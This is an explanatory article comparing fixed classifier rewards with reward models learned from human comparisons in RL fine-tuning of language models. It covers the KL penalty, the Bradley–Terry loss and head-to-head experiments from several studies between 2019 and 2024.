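# Fixed Classifier Rewards and Reward Models Learned from Human Comparisons

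## What are the two kinds of reward, and how is each one made?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of writing, so it copies the faults of that writing as well as its virtues. Reinforcement learning is one way to change the model afterwards. The model writes something, the result receives a numerical rating called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated text more probable. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.

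The rules of a board game supply its reward, but no comparable rules exist for a polite reply or a good summary, so developers have to use an existing model as the source of reward or train a new one. For a fixed classifier reward, they take a classifier that somebody trained for another purpose, such as detecting toxic comments, and use its score unchanged. To make a learned reward model, they usually show people two or more outputs for the same prompt, ask which is best, and train a new network to predict those choices. Training a policy against a learned reward model is what most people mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI cited when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. In language work, learned reward models mostly replaced fixed classifiers between 2019 and 2022.

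### One round of training

The training procedure is the same for both kinds of reward, apart from the source of the score. Each round begins with a prompt, x, from a collection of prompts. The policy generates an output, y, by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward function takes x and y and returns one number. Then the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters.

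*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) explains that last step for REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE compares the reward for a sampled text with a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. If the reward is above the baseline, each word choice in the text becomes a little more probable in that context. If it is below, each becomes a little less probable. One possible baseline, used in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022), is the reward for the text that the policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token. A sample was then reinforced only if its reward was higher than that text's. The paper made its updates with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as most later work does. PPO keeps the same idea but restrains how far a single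 update can shift the probabilities.

The algorithm usually receives one reward for the whole output. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one prompt and one completion as a complete episode, whereas a robot or a game-playing program would go through many steps. The algorithm therefore has no information about which words led to the score. It also needs only the reward function's output, not its inner workings. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a word-counting formula, a remote web service or a neural network.

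Training on the raw score alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on this modified reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here r(x,y) is the score from the classifier or the reward model. π(y|x) is the policy's current probability of output y given prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the starting model's probability of the same output. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy is trained to increase R.

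If the starting model gave a continuation a probability of one in a million and the policy now gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, so the continuation must score at least that much higher than the alternatives to justify the change. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured here in nats, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats in their sentiment task, where the policy wrote 24 tokens at a time. This means each token had roughly one and a half times its original probability, on a geometric average. Faal and colleagues used the same penalty with a target of 18 nats for outputs of at most 20 tokens, which allows the policy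 to move much further from the starting model.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them within the range of text where the score still means something. In their style tasks it was also part of the goal: labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. (How well the penalty has held up since is a later question.)

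There is an exact formula for the policy that this objective favours:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. When β is 0.1, if two outputs began equally probable and their scores differ by 0.23, the higher-scoring one ends up about ten times as probable as the other. Only differences in score between outputs for the same prompt matter, so adding 5 to every score does not change the resulting probabilities.

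### Turning a classifier into a reward

A typical two-class classifier computes a single unbounded number, then uses a function called the sigmoid to convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. Either number can serve as the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network on Amazon product reviews, half positive and half negative, to predict whether a review was positive. Their reward was the network's log-odds that a text is a positive review, log[p/(1−p)], where p is the probability. This reward is unbounded, and it is zero when p is 0.5.

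Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored each output with Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's free service for rating the toxicity of text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (highly toxic). Because a reward must be higher for better outputs, they trained on 1 minus the Perspective score. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses the same reward.

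The choice between the two scales sounds like bookkeeping, but it changes what training pays for. Take a classifier that grows more confident that a text is positive:

| Change in the classifier's probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

A probability reward increases very little once a text is safely in the right class, whereas a log-odds reward keeps increasing at about the same rate, however positive the text already is. By the formula above, a reward between 0 and 1 can favour one output over another by a factor of at most e^(1/β), while a log-odds reward has no such limit.

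Unbounded rewards can also destabilize training. One reward in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) adds up each word's sentiment score from VADER, a word list scored by human annotators. PPO training collapsed when the total could grow without limit, so the researchers limited it to between −10 and +10.

Developers also decide how much text to score at a time. Besides rating whole outputs, Wu and colleagues tried calling Perspective after every sentence and rewarding the change in the score, so that a toxic sentence lowered the reward at the point where it appeared. They then used Perspective to measure the worst toxicity among four samples per prompt, averaged over prompts. It was 0.192 for the untrained GPT-2 model, 0.130 after training on whole-text scores and 0.081 after training on sentence-by-sentence scores. Both training methods used the same classifier,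 so the whole improvement from 0.130 to 0.081 came from how the researchers turned its output into a reward.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A learned reward model starts from human comparisons. Early on, Ziegler and colleagues tried something like asking people for marks out of ten, but people struggled to score consistently, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four continuations or summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

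So the method has to turn unreliable choices into a stable score. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for estimating strengths from the results of paired contests. It gives each item a score and assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the sigmoid again, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

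loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives continuation A a score of 1.2 and continuation B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a person would choose A 69% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then raises the score of the chosen continuation and lowers the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model had assigned to the continuation that wasn't chosen, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. If the labeller chose A and a few updates move the scores to 1.5 and 0.1, the predicted probability of A rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22.

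When many labellers make conflicting choices, the scores don't grow without limit. If 69% of people prefer A, the loss on that pair is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than the other text's, because 0.8 is the log-odds of A being chosen. The two kinds of reward are similar in that the review classifier outputs the log-odds that a review is positive, and the difference between two reward-model scores is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one text to the other.

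The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the choice between A and B as well as 1.2 and 0.4 do. This doesn't affect the ideal policy, which also depends only on differences between scores. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs to keep the scale consistent.

Labellers also chose the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, so that they could judge more text after reading a prompt once. The loss is the negative logarithm of e^r for the chosen output divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model was a copy of the starting language model with a new final layer that returns one number. It was trained on the human data for only one pass, to avoid memorising a small dataset.

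All of this assumes that one number per text can account for people's choices. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair. But if two groups of labellers want different things, the model can represent that difference only as noise.

### How preference training took over

The first rewards in this line of work were formulas. Ranzato and colleagues trained directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many short word sequences a translation or summary shares with a human-written reference. Their method raised ROUGE for summaries from 13.0 to 16.2 and BLEU for translations from 17.7 to 20.7. They also found that training on one score mainly improved that score. Summaries trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, worse than the 8.2 from ordinary training with no reward. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018)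 reports that training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE but gave summaries that people found hard to read, and that mixing in the ordinary training loss helped.

Ranzato and colleagues had noted that any other metric could replace BLEU or ROUGE, and classifiers were an obvious candidate. By 2019, dialogue researchers were using sentiment as a reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), Saleh, Jaques and colleagues penalised a chatbot according to how likely its replies were to be toxic, as estimated by a classifier trained on 160,000 web comments. They believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended conversation. Before reinforcement learning, their chatbot swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training on the toxicity reward cut that by more than two thirds.

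Researchers often combined a classifier with other scores, since a cheerful reply isn't necessarily a good one. *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot* (2020) trained a chatbot on a weighted sum of three rewards: a sentiment classifier's score and two measures of whether the reply fitted what the user had written.

Preference training developed alongside this work, at first outside language. In the 2017 paper with the chess analogy, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated agent attempting a task, and fitted a reward to their choices. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models two years later. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the next projects had people choose between two outputs instead of four and focused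 on summarization, and general question answering followed. The best-known result was OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, whose reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. ChatGPT used nearly the same method.

Classifier rewards were still in use well after preference training had become standard. *Let the Models Respond* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) used a publicly available hate-speech detector as the reward for two chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Since 2024, another kind of fixed reward has become central to training models for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

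### Four properties behind the contrast

Classifier rewards and preference rewards usually differ in at least four ways at once, and each of these can change without the others. The two are therefore not points on one scale, though people tend to speak of them that way.

As the names suggest, a classifier learns from classes (toxic or not, positive or negative), while a preference model learns from choices between outputs. Labels can also take other forms. In a question-answering task, Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark the irrelevant or false parts of an answer and to note missing information. Lambert describes reward models for reasoning that learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect. These models use nearly the same network as a preference model and an ordinary classification loss.

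These rewards also differ in the text that people labelled. Perspective was trained on comments from online platforms and the review classifier on Amazon reviews, neither of which a policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues had people label the language model's own continuations of book passages, so their reward model had at least been trained on the sort of text it would have to score. This difference isn't inherent to using comparisons, since one could also collect class labels on a policy's outputs or comparisons between web comments.

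The labels also reflect somebody's goal. Amazon reviewers were reporting whether they liked a product. Ziegler and colleagues wrote instructions specifically for training their policy, telling labellers to reward "positive and happy" continuations, and gave them about fifty examples. A borrowed classifier reflects the goal behind its original labels, which may or may not be close to what the borrower wants.

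Finally, developers can update a learned reward model as the policy changes, but they commonly keep it frozen during a training run, like a fixed classifier. In their summarization work, Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels throughout training and refitted the reward model as they went (online collection). For the style tasks, they also collected all labels before training and left the reward model unchanged afterwards (offline collection).

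Quite a few set-ups combine features of both kinds. Faal and colleagues built a toxicity classifier specifically to serve as a reward, but trained it on class labels for about 1.8 million web comments. They also trained it to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, so that it would be less prone to treat a mere mention of a minority as toxic. The sentiment experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper best known for a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, used comparisons made by an existing classifier. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, which gave 150,000 pairs of the model's own text, and used a downloaded sentiment classifier to choose the better text in each pair.

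| Reward | Form of label | Labelled text | Whose goal | Updated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score, in Wu and colleagues | Toxicity ratings | Online comments | Perspective's builders | No |
| Toxicity classifier of Faal and colleagues | Classes | Online comments | Partly the project's own | No |
| Question-answering rewards of Wu and colleagues | Marked errors | Starting model's outputs | The project's own | No |
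| Sentiment test in *Direct Preference Optimization* | Comparisons by a classifier | Starting model's outputs | The classifier's builders | No |
| Downloaded preference model, used frozen | Comparisons | Usually other models' outputs | Whoever gathered the comparisons | No |
| Offline style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues | Comparisons | Starting model's outputs | The project's own | No |
| Online summarization of Ziegler and colleagues | Comparisons | Current policy's outputs | The project's own | Yes |

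A downloaded preference model is probably the hardest case to fit into the usual contrast between the two kinds of reward. Its labels are human comparisons, as in preference training, but it otherwise resembles a borrowed classifier because other people chose its goal, its training text came from somewhere else, and nobody corrects it when the policy starts writing something new.

Direct tests of the two practices also change several properties at once. In the 2019 sentiment experiment, labellers preferred a policy trained on human choices to one trained on the Amazon classifier, but the two rewards differed in the form of the label, the labelled text and the goal. Updating the reward model during training is the only property we can rule out as an explanation, because the winning policy trained against a frozen reward model.

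## Which reward gave better results when the two were tested directly?

The learned reward gave clearly better results in a 2019 sentiment experiment. Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons in 77% of contexts. Results from two summarization studies in 2019 and 2020 also favored the learned reward, but the fixed reward in both was ROUGE, a word-overlap formula rather than a classifier. The direct evidence about classifiers is therefore largely the 77% result.

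### The 2019 sentiment experiment

The starting model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, further trained on BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens that began and ended at a full stop. The policy added 24 tokens, about a sentence. The researchers showed labellers only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the text off there so that labellers would see whole sentences.

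One policy used a reward model that learned from 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a labeller from the company Scale AI read an excerpt with four continuations from the starting model and picked the most positive and happy one. The other policy used the review classifier's log-odds directly as its reward.

The final test used 1,024 excerpts that neither policy had trained on. For each excerpt, a labeller saw two continuations from each policy, in random order, and picked the best of the four. Three labellers judged each excerpt, and the policy that most of them favoured won it. The researchers ran other contests in the same way:

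| Opponent of the policy trained on 5,000 comparisons | Excerpts won by that policy | Excerpts won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88% | 12% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | 23% |
| Policy trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 52% |

Majority voting makes the gap look a little bigger than it would with a single labeller. If the three votes were independent and all the excerpts equally easy, a 77% majority would mean that a single labeller chose the human-trained policy about 69% of the time. That is still a wide margin, and with 1,024 excerpts the sampling error on the 77% figure is only about 1.3 percentage points.

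Ziegler and colleagues left out error bars because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variation. A repeat of the sentiment experiment might therefore have given a noticeably different result. In their other style task, where the goal was vivid description, a policy trained on 2,500 comparisons did badly, and they attributed this to randomness in the reinforcement learning.

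The table doesn't compare the classifier-trained policy with the starting model, which would have shown whether the classifier helped at all. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to whole policies instead of single texts gives a rough estimate. The 88% and 77% results correspond to leads of 1.99 and 1.21 in log-odds, so the classifier-trained policy would be 0.78 ahead of the starting model and would beat it about two times in three. This assumes that all three policies fit on one scale of quality, which may not be true. But it suggests that the classifier was a usable reward that achieved a bit under half of the improvement that human comparisons did.

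### The classifier in the labeller's place

Comparisons may be a better training signal than a classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues ran a companion experiment that bears on this, although they designed it to test their method under controlled conditions. They replaced the human labeller with a simulated one that always picked the continuation the review classifier scored highest. They trained a reward model on those choices, then trained a policy on that reward model. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the classifier's score.

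Both policies had the same goal, and the researchers could measure exactly how well each met it. They used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats, and repeated each run with five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy trained on the reward model reached nearly the same classifier score as the one with direct access to the classifier. Early in training, the reward model sometimes made learning faster, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues had also seen in 2017.

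Turning a score into comparisons and then back into a score loses a little information and has no lasting benefit. If the designers had wanted exactly what the review classifier measures, using it directly would have worked at least as well. The advantage in the human test probably came from what people preferred, the text they read, or the network that learned their choices.

The simulated labeller's choices were also always consistent, so the human reward model won despite having much noisier training data. When two human labellers judged the same four continuations for sentiment, they picked the same one only 38% of the time. A labeller and a researcher agreed 44% of the time, and two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

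Although 5,000 noisy human choices were enough and the simulation needed at least 20,000 clean ones, it doesn't follow that human taste is easier to learn than a classifier. The simulation used a demanding standard, which was how closely a policy could match the classifier's score under direct training. The human test measured only which of two policies people liked more, and results were about the same with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons. The human experiment also used a larger language model, which may learn more from each label.

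### What the 77% leaves open

The classifier had learned from product reviews, but the policy was writing fiction. A review is positive when its author likes something, while happiness in a novel comes mostly from the events and the characters' feelings. The instructions asked labellers to consider the events and the moods of the characters and narrator. Some of the published samples show the difference. One prompt ends with a woman rising calmly to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued with lines that could come from a hotel review: "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The human-trained policy had Gunnar smile at her and wait for her to smile back.

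The human-trained policy may have found a shortcut of its own. Of its nine published sentiment samples, seven mention a smile, compared with two of nine for the classifier-trained policy and none for the starting model. Smiling characters are a quick sign of a happy scene, and labellers may have rewarded them for that reason. (Nine samples are far too few to be sure.)

The two reward networks were also very different in size. The classifier had 6 layers, while the reward model began as a copy of the 36-layer language model, so it started with everything GPT-2 had learned about English. A larger pretrained classifier, trained on the same Amazon reviews, might have worked better on fiction and closed part of the gap. Ziegler and colleagues didn't try one, so some of the 77% could be due to the reward model's size and pretraining.

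The two rewards also had different goals. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The review classifier had no such rule. A coding error showed how strongly the human reward had learned it. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in one run, so the policy was trained towards the text labellers would like least while still writing natural English. It soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the prompt. In the final test, the classifier-trained policy would have lost any comparison in which labellers applied this rule against it. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so the effect on the 77% could be large or negligible.

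The judges came from the same Scale labelling pool as the people whose choices had trained the winner. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), acknowledges that the labellers' preferences didn't always match the researchers'. In the summarization task, for instance, labellers favoured copied sentences more than the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a policy can succeed by fitting the labellers' preferences even if the labellers were judging the wrong thing.

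These labellers are the right judges if the aim is to please them. But if the aim is to write fiction that readers in general would consider happy, the human-trained policy had an unfair advantage, because it had already learned this group's habits. Using a new group of readers would have removed that advantage. For a goal as simple as happiness, they would probably have favoured the same policy, though perhaps by less.

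It is also unclear whether the two policies had moved equally far from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy allowed to move further earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text. If the classifier-trained policy had stayed closer than the other, it had less room to become cheerful. If it had moved further, labellers may have rejected its text for being clumsy rather than for not being happy enough.

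The paper gives a target of 10 nats for the human sentiment runs. The target of 8 nats applies to the small model's learning curves in the simulated-labeller experiment, and the paper gives no figure for the classifier-trained policy that people judged. There is also some doubt about the 10. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which closely reproduced the learning curves from OpenAI's released code, lists 6 nats for both style tasks, which matches the paper for descriptiveness but not for sentiment. The reproduction compared training curves and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it can't settle the question. A difference of a few nats probably wouldn't turn an even result into a 77% win rate, but there isn't enough published information to check this.

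These gaps narrow the claim that the experiment can support. A large reward model, trained on the policy's own kind of text with instructions written for the task, beat a small classifier trained on text from another domain. This is good evidence against using that classifier for that task, but much weaker evidence about a classifier built with the same care as the reward model.

### The same contest in summarization

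The summarization studies avoid some of these problems but introduce another, because ROUGE needs a human-written reference summary for every document, whereas a classifier can score any text on its own. Like the review classifier, though, ROUGE stays the same during training and isn't fitted to human judgments of the kind of text the policy writes.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, first examined whether ROUGE scores agree with human judgments of summary quality. They used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one reference summary, and five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each on a scale from −1 to 1. Earlier work had found ROUGE fairly reliable for ranking whole systems, because errors average out over many documents, but reinforcement learning rewards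 one summary at a time.

The researchers then trained a reward on the same ratings. They used BERT, a pretrained language model that they left unchanged, to convert each article and summary into numbers, and trained a small network on top. The ratings were absolute scores, but the best version learned from pairs of summaries of the same article. It treated the summary with the higher average rating as preferred and used the Bradley–Terry loss. Five summaries give ten pairs, so 500 articles supply up to 5,000 pairs. Fitting the ratings directly worked nearly as well, with a rank correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.51 for learning from pairs.

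In the table, a summary is "good" if its average rating is at least 0.5 and it ranks in the top two for its article.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its top picks that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 41% | 45% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

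The learned reward did better even though it used only the article and the summary, while the other scores also used the reference. It was still wrong about many summaries, so its accuracy was only fair, and that of the other scores was poor.

Böhm and colleagues then trained summarizers with the learned reward. In one test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3. A system trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, while two trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. But the reward wasn't the only difference, because the three systems were themselves different and the top-scoring one also received a small bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

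A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The researchers took one existing summarizer, which selects sentences from an article and then rewrites them, and trained the selecting part either on ROUGE or on the learned reward. Three people rated the results for 20 articles. Summaries from the learned reward averaged 2.20, against 1.75 for ROUGE. They were rated higher for 15 articles and lower for 3. Two of them contained redundant sentences, compared with six from the ROUGE version. The summarizer trained on ROUGE had higher ROUGE scores, with 40.9 on ROUGE-1 against 39.2.

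Twenty articles is a small sample, although the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.0057). Apart from the reward, the only change was a length limit, which the researchers had to add to the version with the learned reward to keep its summaries about as long as the original system's. The labelled summaries came from other systems, so the learned reward gave better results without any labels on the policy's own output.

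### ROUGE against a larger reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. To compare these with ROUGE, they used best-of-N sampling instead of training a policy. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human summaries wrote N summaries of a post, and they kept the one with the highest score. Raising N optimizes the score harder, much as longer training would. They raised it as high as 2,048.

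Labellers then judged the selected summaries. Those selected using ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller N than those selected using the reward models, and their best quality was substantially lower. As N increased further, their quality also fell much faster. An earlier reward model, trained on about three quarters as much data, also beat ROUGE.

This design avoids two of the doubts about the sentiment experiment. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether a reward is a log-odds or an overlap count. The distance from the starting model also has a formula that contains nothing but N:

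KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 2,048 this gives 6.6 nats for every reward, so at any given N, ROUGE and the reward models moved the output equally far. If anything, ROUGE had an advantage, because it compared each candidate with the post's human-written summary, which the reward models were not given.

This comparison used the rewards to select summaries, not to train a model with reinforcement learning. For their own rewards, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality at the same average reward, although the PPO policies had moved further from the starting model to reach that reward. ROUGE and the reward models would therefore probably rank the same under PPO, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

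ROUGE's falling agreement with labellers helps to explain why it stopped being useful so early. On pairs of summaries from the models trained only to imitate, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the better model, trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on such pairs. A fixed score can thus be mildly informative about weak output but useless for training a model whose output is already strong. The reward models kept some of their accuracy even on text from a policy trained to score well on them, though their training data included labelled samples from earlier policies.

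The two reward models also worked on news summaries, although they had no training on news. They agreed with labellers 62.4% and 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A reward can apparently still work on another kind of document if the goal stays the same, as it did between summaries of Reddit posts and summaries of news. The Amazon review classifier, by contrast, was used on a new kind of text and for a somewhat different goal.

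The judges are less of a concern here than in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and compared the labellers' judgments with their own. On one set of paired summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). The same workforce still supplied the training data and judged the results, but there is better evidence that the labellers applied the standard the researchers intended.

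### How much depended on the reference summaries

ROUGE may also have lost because its references were poor. The reference for each Reddit post was its author's own short summary. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model to that summary 61% of the time. Once a model writes better summaries than the reference, rewarding it for resembling the reference can't improve it much further.

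The news references, which come from the same collection Böhm and colleagues used, had worse faults. Labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases of strong preference and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

Later work suggests that better reference answers change the result. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, the overlap formula from machine translation, as the reward for training models to follow general instructions. With high-quality references, BLEU agreed with human preferences as often as strong reward models did. The researchers then trained models on selected difficult instructions, with BLEU as the reward. Across four benchmarks and three base models, these policies were competitive with policies trained on a reward model, and human judges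 rated the two about equally good.

This exception to the earlier pattern makes the summarization results harder to generalise. They show that a learned reward beats overlap with the mediocre references summarization researchers had in 2019 and 2020, but not that it always beats a fixed formula. The exception doesn't directly apply to sentiment or toxicity classifiers, because they score a text without references and so have none to improve.

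## Does the advantage come from comparisons, or from what was labelled?

Most of the advantage probably comes from the text that people labelled and the question they answered about it. When researchers use the same text for both, comparisons and single-output labels produce reward models of similar quality, and neither is consistently better. Comparisons do have a practical advantage, because people are more consistent when they compare outputs than when they score them.

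The two kinds of training are also similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes ordinary reward modelling as training a binary classifier to separate preferred responses from dispreferred ones, and the loss formulas are nearly the same. For a text that a labeller calls good, a classifier's loss is −log σ(r), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with one score in place of the difference between two. Because the classifier scores each text against a fixed zero instead of another text, its labels can record that two answers are both bad, which a comparison can't, but they can't record which of two good answers is better.

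### Why people find comparing easier

A mark out of ten can carry more information than a choice, but Ziegler and colleagues had several problems when they tried ratings early on. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, so their scores needed normalizing. When scores bunched around a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

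Ratings also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted to whatever the policy was writing. Suppose the starting model writes mostly gloomy fiction, and a labeller gives a mildly cheerful sentence an 8. Later, almost every sentence is cheerful, and the same sentence gets a 5. A reward model fitted to both scores is then trained towards two different values for the same text. Comparisons avoid this, because scoring more strictly or generously doesn't change which of two sentences is happier.

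Drift of this kind only matters if labelling continues while the policy changes. It can't explain the 77% win over the review classifier, because the labellers in that experiment judged only the starting model's continuations. Yes-or-no labels can drift too, because a labeller's idea of what counts as happy can shift.

### The same responses, rated and compared

A fair test needs people to label the same text in both ways. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran one at Nvidia for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Annotators read a prompt with two responses and rated each on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers dropped pairs without a clear preference, which left about 7,000.

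They started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and trained reward models on either the ratings or the comparisons. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better and worse response.

| What the reward model learned from | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
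| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of that gap disappeared when the loss included the strength of each preference. Using both kinds of label worked best, so each probably contains information the other lacks. Ratings, for example, miss some fine differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In early experiments, converting ratings into comparisons gave weaker Bradley–Terry models than asking people to compare responses directly.

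The design slightly favoured ratings, because annotators saw both responses when scoring them, so each rating was already partly a comparison. Five-point ratings also contain more detail than the two classes of a toxicity detector. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better response, which isn't the same as training a good policy. Still, the result agrees with Böhm and colleagues' much smaller test on news summaries, where fitting ratings directly worked nearly as well as learning from pairs.

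### Ranked goals and yes-or-no goals

A 2021 result from Anthropic can look like strong evidence for comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters to tell better samples from worse ones, and compared them with models of the same size that only imitated the good samples.

The preference models did much better than imitation on the tasks with a ranked goal, such as the quality of a summary or the pleasantness of a situation, and the gap often grew with model size. On the tasks with a yes-or-no goal, such as whether a Python function passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable, learning to discriminate performed and scaled about the same as imitation.

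Askell and colleagues used the same pairwise loss for both groups of tasks, so their results don't show that comparisons scale and class labels don't. For code, they paired a correct function with an incorrect one and trained the model to score the correct one higher. The two groups differed in goal and dataset, so we can't tell from the experiment which form of label works better for a given goal. The imitation baseline was also unusually strong on code, because the models had already been trained on a lot of Python. Askell and colleagues cite contemporary work on maths problems, with far less training data, in which a correct-or-incorrect discriminator did scale better than imitation as the dataset grew.

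The result suggests a reason to be careful with two-class labels. Happiness and politeness come in degrees, and a label of only positive or negative doesn't show which texts in the same class are happier or more polite.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to comparing the two methods on equal text, and class labels did better. Before fitting preference models to small datasets, Askell and colleagues trained them on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In one version, the model learned to rank text A above text B. In the other, it learned to rank the label "good" above "bad" for A, and "bad" above "good" for B. The second version transferred better to new tasks, by about 5 percentage points on average after training on 500 further pairs and 2 points after 5,000, though results varied a lot between tasks.

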